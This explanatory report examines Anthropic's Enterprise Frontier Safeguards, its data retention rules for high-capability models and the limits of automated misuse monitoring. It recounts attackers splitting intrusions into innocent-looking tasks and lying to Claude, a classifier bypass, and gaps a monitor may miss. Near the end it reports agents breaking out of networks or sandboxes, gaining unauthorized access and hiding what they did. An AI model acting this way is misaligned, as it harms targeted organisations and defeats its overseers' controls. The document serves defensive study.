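# Enterprise Frontier Safeguards: how Anthropic moved misuse investigation to its business customers

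## Mythos-class models and the 30-day retention rule

Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS) is a system for detecting misuse of AI models by people or software inside a business. Anthropic, the developer of Claude, built it for business customers who use its most capable tier of models. Software searches a customer's recent conversations with Claude for signs of serious misuse, such as work on a cyberattack. The customer stores those conversations in its own cloud account, and its staff investigate any alerts the software raises.

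Anthropic announced this design on September 1, 2026, in *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*. The public beta followed in late November. *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use* (Bonifacic, 2026) reported on November 23 that business customers could now keep prompts and responses on their own servers. Two days later, *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026) described the beta in more detail. Anthropic had made the decision public almost three months before this coverage, although readers who first heard of EFS from it could think the decision was new.

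The choice changed a rule that was only twelve weeks old. Since June 9, 2026, conversations with these models had been stored for 30 days by default, and a small group of Anthropic reviewers could read those that automated systems flagged. Anthropic applied the rule only to this tier of models because of what they can do.

### One model under two names

Mythos-class is Anthropic's name for the tier above its Opus models. The first, Claude Mythos Preview, came out in April 2026 and went only to participants in Project Glasswing, a program for cyber defenders and companies that maintain critical software. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention* (2026) counts roughly 50 participants in April and 150 in June. The general public got its first Mythos-class model on June 9, when Anthropic launched the two products announced in *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*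 (2026).

The current versions are Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, both released on November 9. They are the same underlying model at the same price, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), but they differ in safeguards and in who may use them. Fable is open to everyone and has strong restrictions on cybersecurity and biology. To use Mythos, an organization has to apply through one of two verification programs, one for security work and the other for the life sciences.

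When Fable's safeguards flag a user's request, a weaker model answers instead. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, most Claude applications send flagged cybersecurity queries to Opus 4.8 and flagged biology queries to Opus 5, while developers who connect their own software to the model have to set up the fallback themselves. But a user who got completely past Fable's safeguards would effectively have Mythos, and Fable is the version that ordinary businesses run.

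That matters most in cybersecurity. Defenders routinely look for flaws in programs and write code that exploits them so that they can repair the flaws, but the same tasks are central to an attack. In its June launch post, Anthropic described Mythos-class models as skilled at both tasks and at the surrounding stages of an intrusion, such as scouting a network and moving from one machine to the next. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* reports that in Anthropic's own testing, Mythos took 31 minutes to write a working exploit for an already disclosed vulnerability in the Windows kernel, the core of the operating system. Many organizations take far longer than that to install a fix. By the end of June, in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic rated Mythos 5 above all but the most skilled human experts at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities.

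The newer versions are stronger still. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.2 scored 76.3% on CyScenarioBench, a cybersecurity benchmark, compared with 61.7% for Mythos 5.1. On a second test, CVE Rediscovery, Mythos 5.2 scored 89.6%, compared with 78.3% for Mythos 5.1.

Anthropic applies its extra rules to these models through a formal list. Anthropic's *Covered Models* defines a Covered Model as one whose capabilities are a substantial step up from earlier generations and create elevated risk if someone misuses them. The list has six entries: Fable and Mythos in versions 5, 5.1 and 5.2. Claude Opus 5.5 is not on the list, although with its safeguards off it scores 67.6% on CyScenarioBench and 81.3% on CVE Rediscovery, ahead of Mythos 5.1 on both. Its absence is consistent with the definition, because cyber skill is only one of the capabilities considered. But a business that avoids Covered Models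 to avoid the retention rule can still get much of the capability that Anthropic gives as a reason for the rule.

### What Anthropic could see before June

Many of the businesses that the rule affected had an arrangement called zero data retention (ZDR), under which the provider does not store prompts or responses after returning the response. Anthropic approves ZDR for each organization separately, and only for eligible APIs and for Claude Code, its coding tool, when a business uses Claude Code through those APIs or on an Enterprise plan.

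Zero data retention (ZDR) has always had exceptions. Anthropic reserves the right to store a ZDR customer's inputs and outputs where it needs them to comply with the law or combat misuse or harm. It also always keeps the results of its safety classifiers to enforce its usage policy.

Those classifiers were the main safeguard on ZDR traffic. A real-time classifier is a separate, smaller AI system that examines a request or response during the exchange and can block it. Because some dangerous requests closely resemble innocent ones, Anthropic sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless so that fewer harmful ones get through. *Redeploying Fable 5* calls this a safety margin, and the company made it wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch. The classifiers still intervened in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, according to the June launch post.

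Classifiers also miss things, and people can trick them. Within days of the June launch, researchers at Amazon found a prompting technique that got Fable 5 to identify a number of software vulnerabilities and, in one case, produce code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic's review found that much weaker models could do the same, so the damage was slight. Anthropic then trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in more than 99% of cases but raises more false alarms during routine coding. The fix was quick because somebody had reported the problem, and an unreported bypass is harder to find if the conversations in which it worked no longer exist.

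Before June, Anthropic could inspect a zero-retention customer's requests as they arrived, block them, and keep a record of the classifier's results. It could not routinely reopen earlier conversations or compare them with current ones to see whether they belonged to the same project. Pogorelec also describes the older ZDR safeguards as a screen on individual requests. If a user divided an attack into steps that each looked harmless, the record would show only clean results. The exception for combating misuse probably helped only where something had already aroused suspicion.

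### The rule of June 9

Anthropic responded by storing the text for 30 days. As first published in *Data retention practices for Mythos-class models*, the rule applied to organizations with ZDR. For traffic to a Mythos-class model, it overrode any zero-retention agreement the customer had negotiated. Nothing changed for consumer accounts, because Anthropic already stored their conversations, and all other Claude models stayed under their existing terms. Forrester told its clients that there was no opt-out. A company that could not accept storage had to use a different model.

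The first step was to store every prompt sent to a Mythos-class model, and every response from it, for 30 days on every platform that offered the model. Anthropic held the data for customers who bought directly from it or through the Claude Platform on Amazon Web Services (AWS). For those who used Amazon Bedrock or Google Cloud's agent platform, which are the cloud companies' own services for running AI models, the data stayed in Amazon's or Google's environment. Customers could also limit retention to part of their business. On Anthropic's own platform, they could turn it on for a particular workspace and keep ZDR in the others; on Microsoft's, they needed a separate Azure subscription. Anthropic promised not to train new Claude models on the stored text or use it for any purpose other than safety.

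Automated systems then assessed the stored conversations for harmful content, and most were meant to receive no further review. Anthropic's employees could open a conversation only if the systems had flagged it for potential serious harm or the customer had asked in writing for a review.

When a flag led to human review, a small set of approved reviewers read the data using tools that prevented them from exporting, copying or downloading it. A log that the reviewers could not alter or suppress recorded each time they opened the data. After 30 days the system automatically deleted everything except material that was part of a safety investigation or that Anthropic was legally required to keep.

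Anthropic later loosened some of this wording. *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, the successor to the June text, describes human review through a "controlled access path". It gives a flag for potential harm as only one example of what can lead to review, and the harm no longer has to be "serious". The sentence about tools that prevent copying is gone. The exception to deletion now covers anything the automated systems have flagged, whereas the June version required a safety investigation. Read literally, the new exception could keep a conversation on file past the 30 days because of a false alarm, before anyone had looked at it. A bank's lawyers would read the two versions differently, although the practice may not have changed and the *Covered Models* list still uses the narrower phrase about investigations.

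Anthropic justified the whole procedure by saying that some misuse is visible only across many requests. Someone may try hundreds of small variations of a forbidden prompt until one works, or spread an espionage or extortion campaign over many sessions. A check that examines each request alone and keeps no record is unlikely to detect either. In the September announcement, Anthropic added that the most sophisticated misuse can also run across several accounts, so detecting it requires correlating activity over time and between users. This is a sound argument that somebody has to store the conversations for a period and that software has to analyze them together, but it leaves open who should hold them and whose employees should read the suspicious ones.

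Under the June rule, Anthropic answered the second question. When the automated systems flagged a business customer's conversation, a reviewer approved by Anthropic read the prompts and responses and judged whether the misuse was real. The customer could request a review, and eligible organizations could add their own encryption keys and logs showing when someone had accessed their data. But the published procedure gave the customer's security team no role in deciding what a flag meant. Forrester had described Fable's real-time safeguards as a control that businesses depend on but do not operate, and the description fits the investigations equally well. The arrangement did mean that the person judging the flag did not work for the organization whose conduct was in question.

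### From June to November

On June 12, three days after the launch, the US government placed export controls on both new models, which barred foreign nationals from using them. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day. By September 1, the retention rule had therefore applied to live Fable traffic for little more than two months, which left little time to learn how well it worked.

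Customers, particularly in regulated industries, objected to the length of the retention period, and by August both leading American developers were working on alternatives. OpenAI previewed a monitoring system compatible with zero retention on August 19, according to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026). A day later Sholto Douglas, a member of Anthropic's technical staff, wrote on X that Anthropic had been working with more than 100 customers on a system that would keep the data on customer-owned infrastructure. The Stack's *New Anthropic safety system will let customers keep control of data* treated the post as apparent confirmation of earlier reports. OpenAI published first, but Anthropic must have begun consulting that many customers well before August 19, so EFS was not simply a reply to OpenAI.

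Anthropic formally announced EFS on September 1 alongside Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) treated the safeguards as part of the release and one of several answers to customers' concerns. EFS was not yet ready, and until it was, Anthropic offered eligible customers zero data retention on Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, and later on Fable 5.2. The *Covered Models* terms limit this offer to a customer's own internal business applications and allow Anthropic to withdraw it, for instance in response to misuse. Real-time classifiers stay on while zero data retention is in effect.

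For the customers who accepted, this roughly restored the situation before June. They were using models that Anthropic had said needed monitoring across requests, but there were no stored conversations to monitor. The gap lasted from the start of September until at least late November, when the beta opened, and longer for anyone who had not yet moved to EFS. Anthropic evidently judged the risk tolerable for a selected group of businesses over a limited period. That is hard to reconcile with its reasoning in June, when its published rule made no such exception.

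The beta kept 30-day retention as the default for every Covered Model. Businesses that have neither adopted EFS nor received the temporary exemption are still subject to the June procedure, in which Anthropic's approved reviewers read what the automated systems flag.

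## How Enterprise Frontier Safeguards works

EFS divides the work that the June rule created. Anthropic still runs the automated search, except on some platforms where a cloud company runs it, and the customer does the rest.

Suppose a programmer at a bank asks Claude Fable 5.2 to look for security flaws in the bank's payment software. The bank buys access directly from Anthropic, through the Claude Platform, and has set up EFS. This example follows the Claude Platform version because Anthropic documents it more fully than the versions that Amazon and Google operate.

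### From the request to the customer's storage

The request goes first to Anthropic's servers. Real-time classifiers check it and the model's response, as they would for a customer without EFS. Pogorelec describes the new monitoring as a layer on top of these checks. No employee of Anthropic or the bank takes part at this stage. The bank pays the normal price for the request, and Anthropic promised in September that EFS would not affect the model's behavior or customers' rate limits.

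The system then sends a record of the exchange to a storage account that the bank controls. Anthropic's *API and data retention* calls these records Sealed Safety Data. Anthropic now calls the older zero-retention arrangement Legacy ZDR. Under the new one, EFS ZDR, "not stored" means only that Anthropic does not store the data.

The bank's storage account would be with Amazon S3 or Google Cloud Storage. The bank sets the access policies and audit logging, so its administrators decide which employees can open a conversation. Pogorelec reports that neither Anthropic nor its cloud partners keep a copy after the transfer. After that, only automated monitoring systems on their side can access the text. Anthropic and its partners may not use it to train models or classifiers. The restriction on classifiers means Anthropic gives up real examples that could have improved its detectors.

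Anthropic does not charge for EFS, but the bank still pays part of the cost of monitoring its own traffic. Its cloud provider bills it for storing the data, reading and writing it, and moving it out of the provider's network (egress). The bill may be small because text takes up little space. But programs that use the API usually resend the whole conversation with each new request, so a long session with an AI agent could produce a lot of stored text unless the system removes the duplicates.

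If an administrator mistakenly changed a permission and the system could no longer write to the storage account, Anthropic could refuse further requests, which would stop the bank's work. It could keep answering and leave a gap in the record. Or it could hold the text itself until the account worked again, and so store what it had promised not to store. *API and data retention* does not state which of these would happen. The closest rule it gives is that the API rejects requests to Fable 5, with an error message, from organizations whose retention settings do not meet the requirement for Covered Models. This suggests that Anthropic would refuse requests, but the rule is about a setting in Anthropic's console, not storage that fails later.

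Some features send text outside this path because they only work if Anthropic stores something. Two of them are unavailable to EFS customers. Customers cannot submit new batches to the batch service, which accepts many requests at once and answers them later, and they cannot run sessions in Claude Managed Agents, Anthropic's service for running AI agents.

Other excluded features may still work. If a developer uploads a document through the Files API, Anthropic keeps it until someone deletes it or it expires. If Claude runs code in one of Anthropic's isolated containers, the container's data can stay there for up to 30 days. Anthropic warns EFS customers not to rely on the API to block such features. The newest versions of its web search and web fetch tools use code execution by default, so developers have to turn code execution off in those tools to stay within EFS. A large company is probably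 more likely to lose control of data this way than through a broken storage account, because a single developer can enable a tool and may never see an error.

### The customer's encryption key

The bank can protect its data further with a customer-managed encryption key, which it creates in its own cloud account. Anthropic's *Customer-managed encryption keys* lists EFS as one way to get such a key. Its rules concern data that Anthropic's own products store, and it does not explain how each rule applies to conversations in the customer's storage. The monitoring probably depends on the key in much the same way, because software cannot analyze text it cannot decrypt.

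The system encrypts conversations with a data key, then uses the customer's key to encrypt, or "wrap", the data key. To read anything later, Anthropic's software must send a request to the customer's key service to unwrap the data key. According to Anthropic, the customer's cloud provider records every such operation in an audit log, so the customer can see when Anthropic's systems used its key. The log is unlikely to list every conversation those systems read, because they can reuse key access for up to an hour before sending another request.

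The same hour delays the cutoff when a customer withdraws access. About an hour after the bank disables its key, Anthropic can no longer decrypt the data it protects. Until then, requests already in progress may still succeed. If the rule applies to EFS data, a customer could block the monitoring software from reading the customer's past conversations at any time, and the software could no longer compare today's request with last week's. Anthropic does not say on its key page whether the customer could keep using Claude in the meantime.

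Deleting the key is more drastic. Anthropic keeps no copy, so nobody can recover the data, and if the bank had an open investigation, it could lose the evidence. An earlier version of Anthropic's *Customer-managed encryption keys*, from June, warned that even revoking or disabling a key would make the data permanently inaccessible. The current version gives that warning only for deletion. A security team that plans to disable the key in an emergency should first find out whether it can re-enable it.

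A customer also cannot remove or replace a key after attaching it to a workspace, the subdivision of an account where many of these settings apply. The customer can renew the secret material inside the key, but according to the June version, switching to a different key requires creating a new workspace and moving the data. The key protects only data written after it takes effect. In June, keys were also limited to US regions and unavailable to organizations that had enabled Anthropic's arrangements for HIPAA, the US law on the privacy of health data. During setup, the customer has to give Anthropic's systems permission to use the key, and an administrator who mistakenly gives that permission to a false identity can expose the data to an outsider.

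For EFS customers using Covered Models, the key also turns off structured outputs, a feature that makes Claude's responses follow a fixed format. A customer that obtained its key through EFS also gets Access Transparency, Anthropic's log of access to customer data, when it attaches its first key. Organizations with Access Transparency cannot call the API directly from a web browser, so they have to route those requests through their own servers. Some applications may therefore need rewriting, even though Anthropic's promise about the model's behavior can still hold.

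### From the rolling window to a Safety Case

Once the conversations are stored, software analyzes a rolling window of them together. In the bank's case, Anthropic runs this software. Wells Fargo, which helped shape the design, said in the September announcement that the bank has custody of the data and Anthropic operates the detection. Anthropic's machines still process the bank's text in readable form, both when the request arrives and when the monitoring software examines it later.

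The software looks for attempts to develop offensive cyber or biological capabilities and for signs that someone has stolen or leaked a customer's credentials. It can also flag an AI agent that goes beyond its user's intentions, for example by exploiting a vulnerability to get into an internal database. Anthropic did not give the window's length in its September announcement. Covered Models require 30 days of retention, and EFS is an alternative way to use them, so 30 days is a reasonable guess.

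Suppose that, a few days after the programmer's first request, someone using the same credentials asks for code to exploit one of the flaws and then for a way to copy customer records without being noticed. If the software detects a pattern, it creates an alert called a Safety Case. The alert contains no prompts or responses, so the bank can pass it through its ordinary security systems without spreading confidential text. The security team can collect the Safety Case from the bank's storage or request it through an API, and can feed it into its SIEM alongside alerts from other systems. To see what the user wrote, an investigator has to open the stored conversations under the bank's access rules. Employees of Anthropic and the cloud provider cannot review these conversations.

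It is unclear whether Anthropic also receives a copy or summary of the alert. In September, Anthropic said that flags go directly to the customer and that no review by its own employees is required. Neither statement rules out an automatic copy or a count of each customer's alerts. Anthropic's *API and data retention* does not settle the question either.

Anthropic's software creates the Safety Case, so Anthropic must handle the information at least briefly. The API could then fetch the case from the customer's storage or from a record on Anthropic's servers. Even a count of alerts would let Anthropic notice a customer that had received twenty and was still producing new ones. Without that count, Anthropic would have to rely on other signals, such as the results of its real-time classifiers, which it keeps under ordinary zero-retention agreements.

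The terms are also unclear about whether Anthropic can keep the conversations themselves. In a passage headed "Retention regardless of arrangement", Anthropic reserves the right to keep inputs and outputs for up to two years if its automated trust and safety systems flag a chat or session. The passage refers to ZDR without distinguishing the older arrangement from EFS. Read literally, it lets Anthropic keep flagged conversations under EFS too, and those are the ones a bank would least want to leave its control. This appears to conflict with Pogorelec's report that no copies remain after the transfer.

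Timing may explain the difference. A real-time classifier could flag an exchange before the transfer, and Anthropic could set the text aside then. Anthropic's key page also refers to information about what it "can preserve outside your key", so the company evidently expects to hold some material that a customer cannot lock.

Banks had asked about human review. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* quotes Scott DePasquale, head of the Analysis and Resilience Center for Systemic Risk, a group that includes the security chiefs of the largest US banks. He said that eight members had worked with Anthropic to define, among other things, "under what conditions a human is ever permitted to look". No human at Anthropic may look at the conversations in a bank's own storage. The retention terms give no such assurance for conversations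 that Anthropic has kept under the two-year exception, and a cautious customer would want one in its contract.

### Which parts are optional

In September, Anthropic presented customer-owned storage, customer-managed keys and fully automated review as three separate options. The November beta appears to preserve part of that choice, since Anthropic still treats customer-managed keys as optional in its list of EFS features.

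The same list mentions customers with "Anthropic Human Review off" separately from those with EFS ZDR. This implies that a company can stop Anthropic's employees from reading its conversations without moving them to its own storage, in which case Anthropic would still hold the data.

There no longer seems to be an option in which the customer stores the data but Anthropic's staff can review it. In describing the beta, Pogorelec rules out review by Anthropic's staff and mentions no setting that would allow it. A business that chooses EFS ZDR therefore seems to get both its own storage and fully automated review, and then decides whether to add a key.

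### Differences between cloud platforms

Many large companies use Claude through a cloud provider, and the product they buy determines who handles their data. For some products, Anthropic is the data processor, meaning it handles data on the customer's behalf, even when the product runs on another company's cloud. For the others, Amazon or Google is the data processor and also operates the safeguards.

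| How the customer buys Claude | Data processor | Where the monitoring data goes | Status when the beta opened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Platform | Anthropic | The customer's cloud storage | Available |
| Claude Platform on AWS | Anthropic | The customer's cloud storage | Available |
| Google Cloud, Anthropic-managed | Anthropic | The customer's cloud storage | Available |
| Google Cloud, Google-managed | Google | The customer's storage, within Google's environment | Available |
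| Amazon Bedrock | Amazon | The customer's storage, within Amazon's environment | Available |
| Microsoft Foundry | Anthropic | Azure Blob Storage, as planned in September | Coming soon |

On Bedrock and in the Google-managed version, all the data stays within the cloud provider's environment. Customers had told Anthropic that if they add another trusted data vendor, they may have to notify all their own customers and update those customers' contracts. A bank that already keeps its records with Amazon can avoid this by using Claude through Bedrock, because Anthropic doesn't become another holder of its conversations.

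It also makes Anthropic less likely to learn of an alert. If Safety Cases are part of the data that stays with Amazon, Anthropic would not see them, and Amazon would be the outside company best placed to notice a customer repeatedly triggering them.

In September, Anthropic promised equivalent controls on every cloud. But its list of features for EFS ZDR covers only its own API, and it refers Bedrock and Google-managed customers to Amazon's and Google's documentation. Those customers cannot assume that the same features are excluded, or that revoking a key has the same effects, as on Anthropic's API. Microsoft's customers had no EFS when the beta opened, so they had to accept the 30-day rule, obtain the temporary exemption or choose a model outside the Covered Models list.

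The September plans also included Claude Code and Claude Enterprise, the subscription through which a company's employees use the Claude applications. Pogorelec lists neither among the beta's platforms. EFS may still cover programmers who use Claude Code through the API, because Anthropic applies the retention settings of the workspace where the tool runs. Chats in Claude Enterprise already had standard retention before the June rule, and Pogorelec mentions no EFS option for them.

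### Who is eligible

The beta is public, but customers must request access through a form. According to Anthropic's request page, *Enterprise Frontier Safeguards*, Anthropic will confirm applicants' eligibility, and completing the form does not guarantee access. Eligible organizations then receive setup instructions. EFS ZDR applies only once that setup has taken effect, not upon approval.

Neither the form's introduction nor the September announcement gives criteria that a company could check for itself. On the *Covered Models* page, Anthropic says EFS is intended for organizations whose privacy or regulatory obligations make it difficult to let Anthropic hold their data. *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse* (Kovacs, 2026) likewise presents EFS as a way for zero-retention customers to spot misuse spread across many requests. A small firm with no such obligations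 may not qualify, but it can still use Fable under the standard 30-day rule.

An approved organization can use all six Covered Models under EFS ZDR, although it still needs separate permission for the Mythos versions. To use a customer-managed key, the organization must ask Anthropic's account team, and an administrator must set it up. EFS ZDR and Anthropic's HIPAA arrangement cover different sets of features, so a feature that is eligible under EFS may fall outside the agreement that a hospital needs before it sends patient data.

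Some businesses use Claude through another company's software, such as a coding assistant or a research tool for banks. Anthropic said in September that it was working to support such products when their customers are eligible for EFS. Several makers of these products, including the coding companies Cognition and Factory, endorsed the design in the announcement.

### The temporary exemption

While EFS rolls out, some customers can still use Fable with plain zero retention under a temporary offer Anthropic made in September. The offer excludes the Mythos versions, so Fable's extra safeguards apply to every customer who receives the offer. Anthropic or the cloud provider contacts eligible organizations, and others can ask to be considered through a form. Providers of certain products built on Claude may also extend the offer to their eligible business customers, on terms agreed with Anthropic.

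Anthropic describes the exemption as a limited-time transition to EFS but gives no end date on the *Covered Models* page. Until the transition ends, customers under the exemption go without the rolling window and everything that depends on it. If the bank's programmer had made the same series of requests under the exemption, the classifiers would have examined each request as it arrived, but the conversations could not have been analyzed together later, and the bank would have received no Safety Case.

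A stolen credential is harder to catch for the same reason. Each request the thief sends to Claude may look normal, and comparing the activity with the real user's earlier requests may be the only way to spot the theft. In September, Anthropic said that such thefts are difficult to detect without monitoring traffic for abnormal behavior. A company using the exemption could log what its applications send to Claude and build its own monitoring, but it would not have Anthropic's detectors.

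The gap also lasts somewhat longer than the exemption. Plain zero retention leaves no stored conversations to load into EFS, so a customer that switches starts with an empty window that fills only as its staff and software use Claude. If an attack was already under way, the monitoring would cover only the part after the switch.

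## What the automated monitoring can and cannot detect

Anthropic built EFS to catch attacks that become visible only when software reads many requests together. The company uncovered two such attacks, one in 2025 and one in 2026. Both groups used Claude models that EFS does not cover, so the cases are better evidence of how attackers work than of how well EFS would detect them.

### Two campaigns split into small tasks

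In mid-September 2025, Anthropic noticed suspicious activity that led it to an espionage campaign run through Claude Code. In *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the company says it has high confidence that a Chinese state-sponsored group was behind the campaign. The group tried to break into about thirty organizations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies, and succeeded in a few cases.

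Human operators chose the targets, and Claude did an estimated 80% to 90% of the work. It surveyed the targets' systems, wrote code to exploit weaknesses, collected passwords and extracted data. The operators stepped in for perhaps four to six important decisions per campaign. At the peak, Claude made thousands of requests, often several per second. The operators had given Claude a false explanation of the tasks' purpose and had made each task small and seemingly innocent, so anyone who saw only one would have had little reason to object.

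Anthropic has not explained what made the activity look suspicious. Several requests per second would stand out in a simple count, so Anthropic may have been able to notice the campaign without reading any text. It then spent ten days working out the extent of the operation, banning accounts as it identified them and notifying affected organizations where appropriate. Working out the extent would have been hard without stored conversations.

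A year later, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) described a group of Chinese-speaking operators, two of them undergraduates, who targeted roughly fifty organizations. The group took student data in bulk from an education-technology company, got into a retailer's production systems, and retrieved citizens' names, phone numbers and home addresses from a government agency in Southeast Asia. It also used Claude to look for unknown flaws in security products and network equipment. One automated search found more than a dozen possible flaws in a month, as CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* also noted.

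The operators routinely had a lead AI agent divide the work among many others running in parallel. They saved lists of targets, stolen credentials and instructions between sessions, so a new session could continue the campaign partway through. A single conversation would often have contained only a small part of the campaign. Pogorelec uses this case to explain why EFS looks for patterns across requests. Anthropic banned the accounts and added monitoring, but it has not explained how it found this group either.

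Anthropic caught both groups without EFS, so neither case shows that the older checks fail. The attackers also seem to have worked mainly through their own accounts, which Anthropic could close. EFS monitors the traffic of established businesses, where the danger is that an employee or a thief will misuse the business's account.

The cyber cases in the 2026 report involved Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, and Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on Fable or Mythos. Their stronger safeguards may have stopped or deterred attackers, but Anthropic could also have missed something. The report also covers activity only up to August, when Fable had been public for about two months.

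The older checks examine one request at a time, but programs usually resend the whole conversation with each request, so a check on the latest one can cover everything earlier in that session. It cannot cover another session, another user's account or the separate conversations of agents working in parallel. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes the same gap in OpenAI's existing checks for zero-retention customers, which evaluate each interaction individually, although some serious risks may become visible only across several.

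### How weak signals add up

A longer record helps because a check on a single request reveals little. To use invented numbers, if the attacker's requests look almost like ordinary work, a check might flag 3% of them and 1% of harmless requests. It would miss 97% of the malicious requests, and most of its flags would still be on harmless ones, which are far more common.

Suppose the software counts flags over 200 requests from one user. A harmless user collects 2 flags on average, and an attacker collects 6. If the software raises an alert at 6 flags, it catches the attacker about 55% of the time. Over 500 requests, the averages rise to 5 and 15, and an alert at 11 flags catches the attacker about 88% of the time.

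| Requests counted together | Flags needed for an alert | Attackers caught | Harmless users who trigger an alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 3% | 1% |
| 200 | 6 | about 55% | about 1.7% |
| 500 | 11 | about 88% | about 1.4% |

Detection improves with more requests because the gap between the two averages grows faster than the random variation around them. Between 200 and 500 requests, the gap rises from 4 flags to 10, while the typical variation (standard deviation) in a harmless user's count rises only from about 1.4 flags to 2.2.

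These results use the Poisson approximation, a standard formula for counting rare events. They assume that flags are independent, meaning that one flag doesn't make the next more or less likely. Real traffic would break this assumption. An employee whose job is to test the bank's defenses would trigger the check repeatedly, so false alarms would cluster on people like her. And if the check misses one of an attacker's tasks, it will probably miss similar ones, so extra requests would raise the chance of detection less than the table suggests.

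Anthropic keeps its classifiers' results even under plain zero retention, so it could in principle do all the arithmetic above without storing any conversations. The main reason for storing text, which the example also leaves out, is to let software return to requests that nothing flagged at the time. In the bank's case, it could connect Monday's request for flaws in the payment software with Thursday's question about copying customer records unnoticed, a connection that a list of clean results would not reveal.

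Somebody also has to decide which requests to analyze together. If a large company sends 20,000 harmless requests in the same period, the check in the example would produce about 200 flags by chance, and the attacker's six would be hard to pick out. Counting each user's requests separately avoids this problem, but it splits up an attack that uses several accounts. Anthropic intends its monitoring to work across both time and accounts, but it has not explained how the software groups requests.

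### What the software looks for

Of the kinds of misuse the monitoring looks for, offensive cyber work has the most public evidence behind it, and the hardest part of detecting it is telling it apart from defense. A programmer who asks for flaws in the bank's payment software may be doing her job. Several days of conversations can show whether she moves from repairing a flaw to exploiting it, and whose systems the code is for. They are less useful if she lies consistently. The attackers in 2025 told Claude that it was doing defensive testing, and if every conversation in the window fits such a story, a longer record doesn't disprove it. The bank can check whether it ordered a test, but software that reads only the conversations can't.

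Anthropic says the monitoring targets attempts to develop offensive biological capabilities, but gives no examples. A long record may help less here than it does with cyber intrusions. An automated intrusion can generate hundreds of requests in minutes, while a person planning to misuse a pathogen might ask a few dozen questions over several weeks. With so few requests to combine, detection depends more on recognizing a single dangerous question when it arrives.

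The monitoring matters most at organizations with access to Mythos, which has fewer restrictions than Fable on cyber and biology work. These organizations' legitimate requests also look the most like misuse. Using the same detector settings for every customer could cause constant false alarms at a security company or missed attacks at a bank. Anthropic has not said whether it adjusts EFS to each customer.

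EFS has the clearest advantage over older checks in detecting stolen credentials, because each of a thief's requests may look normal. A company's programs usually identify themselves to Claude with an API key, which is a secret string of characters. Anyone who copies the key can send requests in the company's name.

Anthropic's 2026 threat report describes several attacks that used stolen keys. Criminals linked to ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and demanding payment, took a company's key during a break-in and used it for roughly three weeks to attack other organizations, including a French retail chain. A lone hacktivist used only stolen keys in a month-long campaign against European political parties, news media and think tanks. In one break-in, he took about 140,000 records that included people's political opinions. Anthropic says a thief can resell a stolen key, use computing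 power at the owner's expense, and make the activity appear to be the owner's.

These cases are much closer to the problem EFS addresses than the two espionage operations are, because the traffic came through real customers' accounts. If a key normally used to summarize loan documents is used to scan other companies' networks, software that compares new requests with old ones has a good chance of detecting the change. It might also detect the attack itself without identifying the key as stolen.

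A thief who sells the key is harder to detect. Anthropic found that many stolen keys end up with unauthorized resellers, whose customers may only want cheap help with homework or programming. Their requests are harmless, so the software has to recognize that they don't look like the key owner's work. Network addresses and times of use would help, but Anthropic has not said which of these the monitoring can use alongside the text.

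The software also looks for AI agents that exceed their users' intentions, which can happen without an attacker. Axios' *AI agents have a history of escaping tests* (2026) describes a prototype agent that a co-founder of the security company Horizon3 ran on his home network. The agent found the control page for a sound card, looked up the default password online and logged in. A misconfigured firewall then let it out of his network, and it began scanning other systems. At Armadin, a security startup, an agent in a hacking exercise tried to break out of its virtual machine because it had reasoned that the solution might be on the underlying system.

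METR, a research group that evaluates AI systems, keeps a catalog called *Documented AI Agent Incidents*. It lists 44 cases in which agents took steps clearly against the user's intention. In 25 of them, the agent went beyond its task and also deceived people, for instance by hiding what it had done. On July 30, 2026, Anthropic reported three incidents in which its Claude models had gained unauthorized access to real computer systems.

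An agent's overreach is often visible within one session, because the conversation contains both the user's instructions and the agent's actions. Comparing sessions therefore probably helps EFS less here than it does with stolen keys. Pogorelec gives the example of an agent that exploits a vulnerability to get into an external system, which a good check could recognize from a single conversation. Overreach is harder to identify when the instructions are vague. If an employee tells an agent to get a report finished by any means, it is unclear whether that included opening a colleague's files. EFS also covers only what passes through Claude, so if the agent starts a program that keeps running by itself, what the program does later may never appear in a conversation.

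### What Anthropic has not published

*Zero data retention with Enterprise Frontier Safeguards is now in beta* (Anthropic, 2026) calls the detection in EFS "state-of-the-art". Anthropic does not appear to have published a detection rate or a false-alarm rate to support that description. Bridgewater, Salesforce and Stripe were among the companies that tried EFS in a private beta, so some figures on alerts probably exist. Those figures would reveal little about missed attacks, because customers have no list of the attacks the software failed to notice.

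The closest published figures are for a different check, in which Claude judges each conversation immediately after responding. Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026) tested it in *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment*. Prompted by a short added instruction, Claude states whether the conversation involves a potentially harmful request, what the harm would be and how urgently a person should review it. On Fable 5, this method flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger AI classifier considered potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a false-positive rate of 1%.

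These are good results for a check that takes little compute, and Zhang and colleagues report that it has uncovered large-scale misuse that other methods missed. But the 78% measures agreement with another classifier, so an attack that both systems overlook doesn't count as a miss. The method also judges one conversation at a time, so its scores don't show how well EFS performs on attacks spread over many conversations.

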